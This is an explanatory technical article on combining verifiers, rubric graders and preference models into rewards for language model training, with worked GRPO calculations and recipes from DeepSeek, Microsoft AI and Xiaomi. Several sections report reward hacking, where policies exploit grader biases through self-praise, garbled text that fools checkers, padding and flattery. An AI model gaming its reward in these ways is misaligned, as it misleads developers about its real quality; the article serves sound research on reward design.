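# Composite rewards in language model training: combining verifiers, rubric graders and preference models

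## The three kinds of grader and how their scores train a model

Reinforcement learning is the stage of language model training in which a developer scores the model's own answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, and usually after a round of training on example answers. Pretraining doesn't mark one answer as better than another, so reinforcement learning adds a numerical score called the reward. Many developers now use a composite reward, which combines different kinds of scores, such as a test of whether a program runs and a rating of how helpful the answer seems.

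In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces several answers, which differ because each word is chosen partly at random. A grader scores each answer. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters slightly to make the better-scored answers more likely and the worse-scored ones less likely, and the next round begins with new prompts. An environment is a set of tasks together with the procedure for scoring answers to them. A large training run uses many environments at once, such as mathematics, programming, medical questions and ordinary conversation.

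The policy learns only from the score, so training pushes it towards whatever scores well, which may differ from what the developer wanted. This problem is called reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking occurs when a rise in an imperfect stand-in reward lowers the true objective. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition. It treats a model grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias while quality stays flat or falls. The wider definition is more useful for designing a reward. Under it, a policy hacks its reward when it raises the measured score without doing better at what the developer meant the score to measure.

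To make the process visible, the same team deliberately biased a model grader by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer showed some superficial feature, such as praising itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before this training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

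Real graders carry biases that nobody planted, and they differ by kind of grader.

### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known solution, a test suite or a fixed rule. In mathematics, the policy writes its final result in an agreed place, such as a box, and the verifier compares it with the answer key. In programming, the verifier compiles the submitted code and runs it against test cases. The score is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

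An answer that a verifier passes is almost certainly right, but verifiers also fail many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers for mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct. On average, though, they failed 14% of correct answers, typically because the answer was in an unexpected form, such as "3 hours" where the key had "180 minutes". The share of correct answers they recognised fell to 78% on a harder set of problems and to below 60% in general science. It also fell as the answering model got stronger, so training a better model will not fix the problem.

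One remedy is to use a small language model, which can grade more flexibly, to recheck the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. But some checking models that they had trained specifically for this task were easier to hack during policy training, even though they did better on labelled examples. Empty characters or garbled text could be enough to get an answer accepted, a weakness that a plain program does not have.

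The larger limit of verifiers is the range of tasks they can grade. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that verifiers are reliable because a program can check the outcome, which also restricts them to tasks where such a check is possible. A test suite can't grade, for example, a letter of condolence or an explanation of a diagnosis to a worried patient.

### Rubric graders

A rubric grader is a language model that scores an answer against a written list of criteria. The standard formulation comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each prompt has its own list of k criteria. Criterion j carries a weight w_j, and the grader decides whether the answer meets it (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0). The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

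r = (w_1·c_1 + w_2·c_2 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k)

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a list has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, an answer that misses only one of the essentials earns 2.0 out of 3.0, a reward of about 0.67. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifier is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, where c is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Both graders therefore score answers on a scale from 0 to 1, though a rubric allows many values in between.

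The grader can instead read the whole list of criteria and return one overall rating. This worked somewhat better in the same experiments, but it doesn't show how much each criterion contributed. Other developers use negative weights for faults. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) divides the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights only, so a perfect answer still earns 1 and a bad one can fall below zero.

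Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes rubric graders make in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on medical and science questions with a weak or a strong grader, then had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. The training grader credited more than 53,000 criteria that the whole panel rejected. In these cases it gave full credit for a criterion that the answer only partly met (36%), credited content that the answer never stated (35%), or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but missed the specific point (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

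A better grader therefore helps with misapplied criteria but does much less about the second fault, which is in the list of criteria itself. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The panel of three models compared the original model's answers with those of the policy trained on medical prompts with the strong grader. It rated the trained policy's answers higher on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but rated the original's higher on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy had become more complete, but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. The panel's judgment of overall quality is open to dispute because its members are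 also models, but all three leaned the same way.

### Preference models

Sometimes nobody can write the list, but people can still say which of two answers they like better. A preference model turns such comparisons into a score. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or a judging model pick the better of each pair, and train a model to give the chosen answer the higher number. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss that training reduces fits on one line, here as in the survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*:

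loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one people prefer. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance.

The loss used to train a preference model depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant, which may vary from prompt to prompt. So while a verifier's score of 1 means "correct", a preference score of 1 has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

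Preference models typically err by rewarding an answer for looking good. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Preference models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4%. The models' preferences were close to people's on list formatting, but on jargon and vagueness the separately trained scoring models disagreed with people more than half the time. The training pairs seem to be part of the cause. When only one answer in a pair used a list, for example, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and a model can learn such a regularity as a shortcut.

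Removing one shortcut does not necessarily help. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a preference score during training, the answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open factual questions. This shift in tone and accuracy did not happen in training without the penalty.

### From scores to updates

The algorithm that turns scores into changes in the policy matters as much as the graders do. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group:

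advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Each update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. The algorithm also caps how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model. Both limit the change without altering how answers within the group are compared.

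Suppose a verifier is the only grader and one of four answers to a maths problem passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The passing answer is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it. The average squared distance is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for the passing answer and −0.58 for each failing one. The advantages for other groups of four are as follows.

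| Answers that pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows describe saturated groups, in which every answer gets the same verifier score. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing from the verifier on that prompt. In the other rows, a rare result has an advantage larger in magnitude than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the advantages grow. In a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, a single correct answer would have an advantage of about +7.9.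 Some developers regard this as a distortion. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 leaves the division out, and Mistral's Magistral divides by the spread across a whole batch of prompts instead.

The table also shows the effect of a grading error. If two of the four answers are right but the verifier marks one wrong because of its units, that answer gets −0.58 instead of +1.00, and the update makes a correct answer less likely.

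GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding the same amount to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by ten, changes nothing. The missing zero point of preference scores therefore doesn't matter. The policy learns from the relative differences among the rewards for answers to one prompt. This may help explain a finding by Plesner and colleagues, who trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different rubric graders. Graders that agreed better with leading models on individual criteria did not reliably produce better policies. Training with one such grader gave a HealthBench score of 0.37, while training with a grader that had lower agreement gave 0.46. Plesner and colleagues observe that agreement on single criteria does not measure whether the weighted rewards rank competing answers in the same way.

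### Why developers combine graders

Each grader misses something that another can measure. A verifier checks only the result. Training on rule-based rewards alone left the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with poor readability, a mixture of English and Chinese, and limited skill at writing and open-ended questions. Rubric graders and preference models can score those qualities, but a policy can earn high scores from them through padding and polish unless something else checks the facts. Plesner and colleagues list style, consistency and length among the qualities a developer may want to reward besides correctness.

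Developers usually combine these scores by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. For example, a developer might give the verifier in each environment a weight of 1 and add a general preference score with a weight of 0.1 across all environments. GRPO acts only on differences within each group of responses, so if the scores vary by different amounts there, their influence on the model may not be proportional to their weights. The preference score may therefore be more than the minor correction its weight suggests.

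## Deciding which tasks get the shared score, and for how long

A score's influence depends on its weight, the tasks it applies to and the number of training steps it is used for. Restricting a preference score to ordinary conversation, rather than applying it to every task, keeps it out of comparisons between answers to a maths problem. The number of steps matters because a policy comes to exploit a grader's weaknesses only over time.

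### Four ways to assign the scores

A developer can send each prompt to a single grader, such as an answer key for mathematics, a test suite for code, or a preference model or rubric grader for conversation. Each grader then scores only the kinds of tasks for which its scores are meaningful. With standard GRPO, the developer also doesn't need to put the graders on a common scale, because the same grader scores every response to a given prompt. The preference model's influence then depends on how many prompts it grades and for how many training steps.

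The strictest version of this approach uses only prompts that a program can grade. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers made such a choice because they did not want to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". But training then never rewards a quality that a program cannot check. Sorting prompts by grader also does not fully separate the graders' effects, because every prompt updates the same parameters. A habit that the policy picks up in conversation can therefore appear in its code.

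Adding a general score to every prompt is useful for qualities that a developer wants everywhere and that the task graders don't measure, such as keeping to one language or stopping when the answer is complete. But the policy can then exploit that score's biases on every prompt, including those where a reliable verifier would have been enough.

Training in stages can give the policy less time to hack the preference score. A developer might train on checkable tasks first and add the preference score near the end. However, each stage can undo some of what the model learned in the previous one. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small model for phones and similar devices, notes that training on all domains at once requires reconciling competing updates, while training on them one after another risks making the result depend on the order.

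In the fourth arrangement, a response to that dilemma, the developer trains a separate specialist model for each domain, each with its own reward, and then merges the specialists into one model. This keeps the graders apart during reinforcement learning, but it requires several training runs, and the merging step can lose some of what the specialists learned.

### How DeepSeek-R1 assigned its scores

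DeepSeek combined the first three arrangements in its R1 model. It trained the predecessor, R1-Zero, on just two rule-based scores with equal weight, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required more computing and complicated the process.

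The company trained R1 itself in four steps. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand example answers in a conversational style, then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that rules could grade. Next it fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 involved reasoning and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. Finally, it ran a second round of reinforcement learning and added the preference scores.

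DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on pairs of answers to the same question, judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept a pair only if the averaged scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers comparable across the whole dataset, so that the model would not learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs, none on reasoning questions. In training, the helpfulness model read only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, which was meant to keep the preference score from interfering with how the policy reasons.

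For the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, and trained the model to score each answer individually. The score covered the whole response, including the reasoning, because the reasoning could also contain harmful content.

Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and received only that set's score. No grader rewarded usefulness on safety prompts, so the policy presumably lost no reward for refusing needlessly. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes another solution, used for a 2026 model, in which a single reward counts both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects and weighs them by the severity of the potential harm.

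*DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward for the second round of reinforcement learning as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward is the rule-based score from R1-Zero. The general reward is the score from the helpfulness or safety model plus a format score. The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. The formula describes a batch that mixes different kinds of prompt, so the reward for any one answer leaves out either the reasoning term or the general term.

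| Kind of prompt | Correctness rule | Format rule | Learned reward model | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science, logic | yes | yes | none | yes |
| Helpfulness | no | yes | helpfulness model, final answer only | yes |
| Safety | no | yes | safety model, whole response | yes |

So the shared components in this recipe were the language score and the format rule, not the preference score. DeepSeek added the language score directly to the reward on both reasoning and general prompts, with no coefficient, which amounts to a weight of 1. Leaving the format score aside, a correct answer to a maths problem with 90% of its reasoning in the target language earns 1.9, and a wrong answer with all its reasoning in that language earns 1.0, so correctness still determines which answer scores higher. If both answers are correct, they earn 1.9 and 2.0, and only the language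 score separates them.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language score, and reported the results in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The model's language stayed consistent with the score, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Performance on the mathematics benchmark was about the same in both runs, while performance on the coding benchmark was slightly worse with the score. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. The test gives little evidence about the size of the effect in R1, which is a far larger model, but it shows that a simple shared score can lower performance on a task it was not meant to change.

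Microsoft AI included a similar score for a different reason. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that foreign words in the model's reasoning appeared alongside growing numerical differences between the copy of the model that wrote the answers and the copy in training, and that these differences eventually destabilised the run. The team found that drawing each word only from the more probable candidates worked about as well as the score at preventing stray foreign words. A developer can leave a shared score out of the reward when a change in sampling has the same effect.

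### Why the preference rewards ran for only 400 steps

The second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, after finding that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The supplement plots a case in which the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising during training while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. According to DeepSeek, the policy can learn to exploit systematic biases in the reward model, which hurts performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

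The supplement doesn't identify the bias or give the mix of prompts in that run. If the helpfulness model graded only general prompts, as in the final recipe, then its bias harmed programming performance through the shared parameters, and sending prompts to separate graders did not prevent this. Either way, the 400-step limit stops training before the damage grows too large, without fixing the helpfulness model. Someone using a different preference model would have to find the stopping point again.

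The preference scores covered a small part of the training. DeepSeek's pool had about 88,000 reasoning prompts, 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 safety prompts, so helpfulness and safety prompts made up 47% of it. The first round of reinforcement learning used 32 prompts per step. If the second round did too, it used 54,400 prompts over 1,700 steps, including 12,800 in the last 400 steps, when the preference scores applied. If those batches also had the same mix of prompts as the pool, the helpfulness and safety models graded about 6,000 prompts, or 11% of the second round's total.

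Scores on benchmarks of human preference rose substantially despite that small exposure. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each step of the process. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a judging model compares answers to open-ended requests. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | Reasoning RL | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
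| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks alone barely changed the preference benchmark scores. AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. The final round, which included a short period of preference training, raised them by 25.5 and 16.7 points. The Codeforces rating also rose by 283 in that round, so the preference training did not visibly harm the finished model's programming.

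The preference scores do not account for all of these gains. The final round's first 1,300 steps did not use them, and the new general prompts were introduced at the same time as the new rewards, so the table cannot separate their effects. The ArenaHard result also partly measures how well the policy learned the preferences of DeepSeek's judge, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's own prompt format to collect those preferences when it built the 66,000 pairs. The AlpacaEval figure is somewhat more reliable because it corrects for the length of answers, but it also depends on a language model as judge. Still, the round produced a gain of 25 points when perhaps one prompt in nine had a preference or safety score, which suggests that such scores can change a model quickly.

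### A general score on every prompt

DeepSeek brought the preference score in late. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, did the reverse and faded a general score out. They trained on 13,000 prompts for writing, instruction following and decision support. Each answer got a rubric score for the requirements of its prompt, a general score from a language model that rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and, where the prompt had constraints such as a word limit, the share of those constraints that a program found satisfied. With all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was:

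reward = (rubric score + constraint score + α × general score) / (2 + α)

For prompts without checkable constraints, the constraint score drops out and the divisor becomes 1 + α. At α = 1, the general score has a third of the nominal weight on prompts with constraints and half on the others. Weng and colleagues lowered α linearly during training. They reasoned that an overall impression helps most early on, when answers differ in obvious ways, and that specific requirements matter more as the answers improve.

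Their comparison of different rewards suggests that the general score contributed little to training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same prompts each time and averaged its results on three benchmarks. The average was 40.3 before training and 47.2 after training with the rubric alone. Adding the general score raised it to 47.8, and adding the constraint checks as well raised it to 49.9. The general score was much more useful for ranking finished answers. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader picks the better answer, the rubric scored 77.0 alone and 84.7 with the general score. The fading weight may partly explain why the general score helped less in training.

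Training with an ordinary preference model as the only reward improved writing by 8.3 points, nearly as much as the full combination's 8.9. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, scores rose 12.1 points with the full combination but fell 1.0 with the preference model alone. This fits the tendency of preference models to reward an answer for looking good.

Training with this composite reward did not damage reasoning in the two larger models that Weng and colleagues checked, although the prompts included no dedicated mathematics or science. On AIME 2024, one model rose from 80.7 to 81.3 and the other from 90.1 to 92.7. The only loss on the three reasoning benchmarks was 0.7 points for one model on a set of graduate-level science questions. The runs lasted about 800 steps, twice as long as DeepSeek's preference phase, so the number of steps alone does not determine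 whether a general score does harm. In these runs, a rubric always accompanied the general score, and the general score's weight decreased during training.

DeepSeek's recipe uses the preference score at the end of training, so no later stage can correct a habit the model learns from it. In the fading schedule, the requirements of each prompt have the most influence at the end. This seems safer if the general score is less reliable than those requirements, but nobody has shown this in a direct comparison. Weng and colleagues did not test a constant weight or any other schedule.

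Microsoft AI's recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a shared score can fade even while its weight stays fixed. The team used one formula throughout:

reward = task score + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × length penalty

The language score starts at 1 and drops by 0.005 for each non-English word in the reasoning, to a minimum of 0. It has a weight of 0.5, so twenty such words lower the reward by 0.05, and two hundred lower it by the full 0.5. The length penalty is the share of attempts that solve the problem, multiplied by the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum length, and it has a weight of 0.25. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 4,000-token answer loses 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10 if 80% of attempts solve the problem, but only 0.0125 if 10% do. The policy can therefore reason at length about hard problems with little penalty.

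During training, Microsoft AI repeatedly doubled the length limit, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At a limit of 64,000, the same answer to the easy problem lost only 0.0125, an eighth of the original amount, although the weight was still 0.25. At 128,000, the team set the weight to zero. The team also trained only on problems that the policy solved in 10% to 80% of its attempts. Every remaining group had both passing and failing answers, so the language and length scores never decided the whole comparison alone.

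### Separate specialists, merged by distillation

In 2026, several developers stopped using all their rewards in one training run. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the problem as a see-saw, in which improving one skill makes others worse. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason, that good results in several domains were hard to get from one reinforcement learning run, even though carefully balancing the domains was in principle an option.

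Their alternative is on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from others while writing its own answers. The developer first trains several specialists from a common starting point, each with the grader for its own domain. A further copy, the student, then answers prompts from all the domains. For each prompt, the matching specialist acts as the teacher. It does not write an answer but calculates how probable each token of the student's answer would have been if it had been writing. In Xiaomi's version, the advantage of a token is:

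advantage = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage from an outcome grader

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.6. The first term is log 2, or +0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. If the student's probability was 0.4 and the teacher's 0.1, the term is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Unlike in GRPO, each token has its own advantage, so the student gets much more detailed guidance from a single answer.

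For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained specialist teachers in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, then merged their abilities into one student model. Programs and a judging model checked the tasks with known answers, and a judging model with detailed rubrics graded helpfulness and safety. The student did at least slightly better than the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On AIME 2025, its score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, compared with the teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, it reached only 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 before the merging to 86.2 after it. That drop, in a quality no verifier measures, looks like a trade-off, although Xiaomi presents the method as avoiding the usual ones.

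DeepSeek made the same change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek also stopped using the kind of preference model it had used for R1. Verifiers and test cases still grade the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this made scoring more robust and needed few human annotations. But because the grader and the policy are the same network, they could share blind spots.

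Training separate specialist models lets a developer weight the same score differently in each. DeepSeek trained specialists for different levels of reasoning effort and used a different length penalty for each. In a single run, the same penalty would have applied to quick replies and long proofs, unless the reward depended on the level of effort. Microsoft AI, by contrast, used the same language and length terms in the rewards for all three of its specialists, which covered science and mathematics, coding and tool use, and helpfulness and safety.

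Developers also have to choose weights when they merge the specialists. DeepSeek's student minimises a weighted sum of its distances from the teachers, and Xiaomi's α sets how much an outcome grader adds to the teacher's guidance. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a developer still has to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and what happens when teachers conflict.

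Some developers avoid part of this choice by leaving out outcome rewards when they merge specialist models into one student. *Motif 3* (2026) reports merging seven specialists with the verifiers switched off. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with twelve and explains that without an added reward, there is no weight to balance and nothing for the student to hack. The method also needs only one answer per prompt, because it doesn't compare answers within a group. But without an outcome reward, the developers lose a chance to push the student beyond its teachers.

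This protection covers only the merging step. Solar Open 2's developers argue that the reward is already implicit in what a specialist has learned. If so, the reward's faults must be implicit there too. If a helpfulness specialist has learned to flatter, the student will learn flattery from it, and no reward curve will show this. Developers therefore have to check each specialist for reward hacking before merging.

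### A return to one run, and the missing weights

Xiaomi has since gone back to a single large run. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity together, with 1,568 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. The larger of its two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. Both models also improved on benchmarks in the other domains despite competing updates, though Xiaomi used distillation from several teachers as well to broaden the models' abilities.

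The graders in that run vary by domain. Tests check code, and in cybersecurity a program compares the type and location of a crash with those of the intended bug. For office tasks, programs check facts such as database entries, while a language model judges the more open-ended requirements. Xiaomi also controls how many prompts from each kind of task enter a batch, because tasks differ in how long they take and how often the policy succeeds. Otherwise, quick tasks could crowd out slow ones and change the balance between rewards even if every weight stayed the same.

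General judgments of quality supplement these checks. When several answers pass the tests, a grader compares them and rewards the better solutions. This resembles a gate, a rule that gives one score only if another has reached a threshold. In open-ended visual design, Xiaomi first refined rubrics for whether the product runs, follows the instructions and has a sound layout. It added a comparison of which design looks better, a less reliable judgment, only after those rubrics were stable.

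Readers can seldom tell from such reports how much each score mattered. DeepSeek published no coefficients for the R1 reward beyond the equal weighting of correctness and format. It says the weights on DeepSeek-V4's teachers typically reflect each teacher's relative importance, but gives no values with the formula. Xiaomi likewise introduces α for MiMo-V2-Flash without giving its value. Microsoft AI's figures of 0.5 and 0.25 are more informative, but a weight alone doesn't show how much a score affected training. If nearly all of a model's answers are already in English, for example, a language score weighted at 0.5 hardly differs from one answer to the next, so it does little to favor one answer over another.

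## Calculating how strongly each score steers training

A score's influence on the policy depends on its weight multiplied by its spread within the group. A language score with a weight of 0.5 that ranges from 0.99 to 1.00 separates rewards by at most 0.005. A preference score with a weight of 0.1 and values up to three points apart separates them by up to 0.3, sixty times as much.

### From the advantage to an influence share

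*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly a score steers training by the correlation between that score and the advantage. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

Let R_i be score i after multiplication by its weight, and σ_i its standard deviation within the group. R is the total reward and σ its standard deviation, so the advantage is A = (R − mean of R) / σ. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the square of the standard deviation. Since R_i is one of the parts of R:

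covariance(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / σ

Here X_i is the sum of the covariances between R_i and the other weighted scores. To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides it by both standard deviations. That of A is 1, because GRPO has already divided by σ, so only σ_i remains:

correlation(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ × σ_i)

This is Theorem 1 of *MO-GRPO*. If the scores vary independently, X_i is zero and the correlation is simply σ_i / σ. The variances of independent scores add up to the variance of the total, so the squares of these correlations sum to 1. Each square is that score's influence share:

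influence share of score i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_K²)

Because the weights are squared, a small difference in weight produces a larger difference in share. Two scores with the same spread and weights of 1 and 0.5 have shares of 80% and 20%. In a worked example with three rewards in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one large-scale reward contributes 14.17 of a total variance of 15.55, or 91%.

Scores are seldom fully independent, and the covariance term can change the result a good deal. For example, a verifier that half the answers pass has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a preference score with a weighted standard deviation of 0.2 is independent of the verifier, its correlation with the advantage is 0.37. If correct answers tend to get higher preference scores, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, the preference score's correlation with the advantage rises to 0.72. If wrong answers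 tend to get higher preference scores, with a correlation of −0.5, it drops to −0.11, and the update on average favours answers with lower preference scores although the weight is positive. A high correlation with the advantage therefore doesn't prove that a score is driving the update, since the score may only be rising along with correctness.

The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, in which the means and standard deviations are fixed. In a real group of 8 or 16 answers, the same equation holds with that group's own means and standard deviations, but these vary between groups.

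### A fixed weight and a rising pass rate

The spread of a verifier's scores depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a fraction p of answers pass, the variance of a score of 1 or 0 is p × (1 − p), which is largest at a pass rate of 50% and shrinks towards zero as the pass rate nears 0% or 100%. If the verifier has a weight of 1, and an independent preference score has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.2, the preference score contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the reward's variance. Its influence share is then 0.04 / (p × (1 − p) + 0.04).

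| Pass rate | Verifier's standard deviation | Preference score's weighted standard deviation | Preference score's influence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 14% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |

As the pass rate rises, the preference score goes from a minor part of the reward signal to most of it, even though its weight stays the same. The two scores have equal influence at a pass rate of about 96%. To keep the preference score's share at 14% throughout, the developer would have to cut its weight from 0.2 to 0.09 by a pass rate of 95%, and to 0.04 by 99%.

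The calculation is symmetrical, so the preference score also has a share of 80% on problems that the policy solves 1% of the time. Filtering out the easiest and hardest problems limits this share. Microsoft AI's rule for MAI-Thinking-1, which allowed only problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%, would keep the share in this example between 14% and 31%.

The preference score's spread can also shrink, because training often makes a policy's answers more alike. If its standard deviation halved by the time the pass rate reached 99%, the preference score's share would be 50% instead of 80%. A developer therefore needs to measure both spreads during training, on answers to the same prompt.

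### When every answer passes

At high pass rates, many groups contain no failures. Suppose four answers to a problem all pass, and their preference scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The verifier adds 1 to every reward, which doesn't change the advantages. The preference scores lie 0.3 and 0.1 either side of their mean and have a standard deviation of 0.224. Weighting the scores scales both their distances from the mean and the standard deviation, so the weight cancels when GRPO divides one by the other.

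| Preference score | Reward at weight 0.2 | Reward at weight 0.02 | Advantage at either weight | Undivided, weight 0.2 | Undivided, weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.004 | −1.34 | −0.06 | −0.006 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.008 | −0.45 | −0.02 | −0.002 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.012 | +0.45 | +0.02 | +0.002 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.016 | +1.34 | +0.06 | +0.006 |

The answer with the highest preference score gets an advantage of +1.34, more than the +1.00 a correct answer gets in a group where two of four pass. A weight of exactly zero would produce no update from this group, but almost any positive weight produces a full-sized one. The only limit comes from the tiny constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, as in Ichihara and colleagues' code, the weight would have to fall to about 0.001 before the advantages shrank noticeably.

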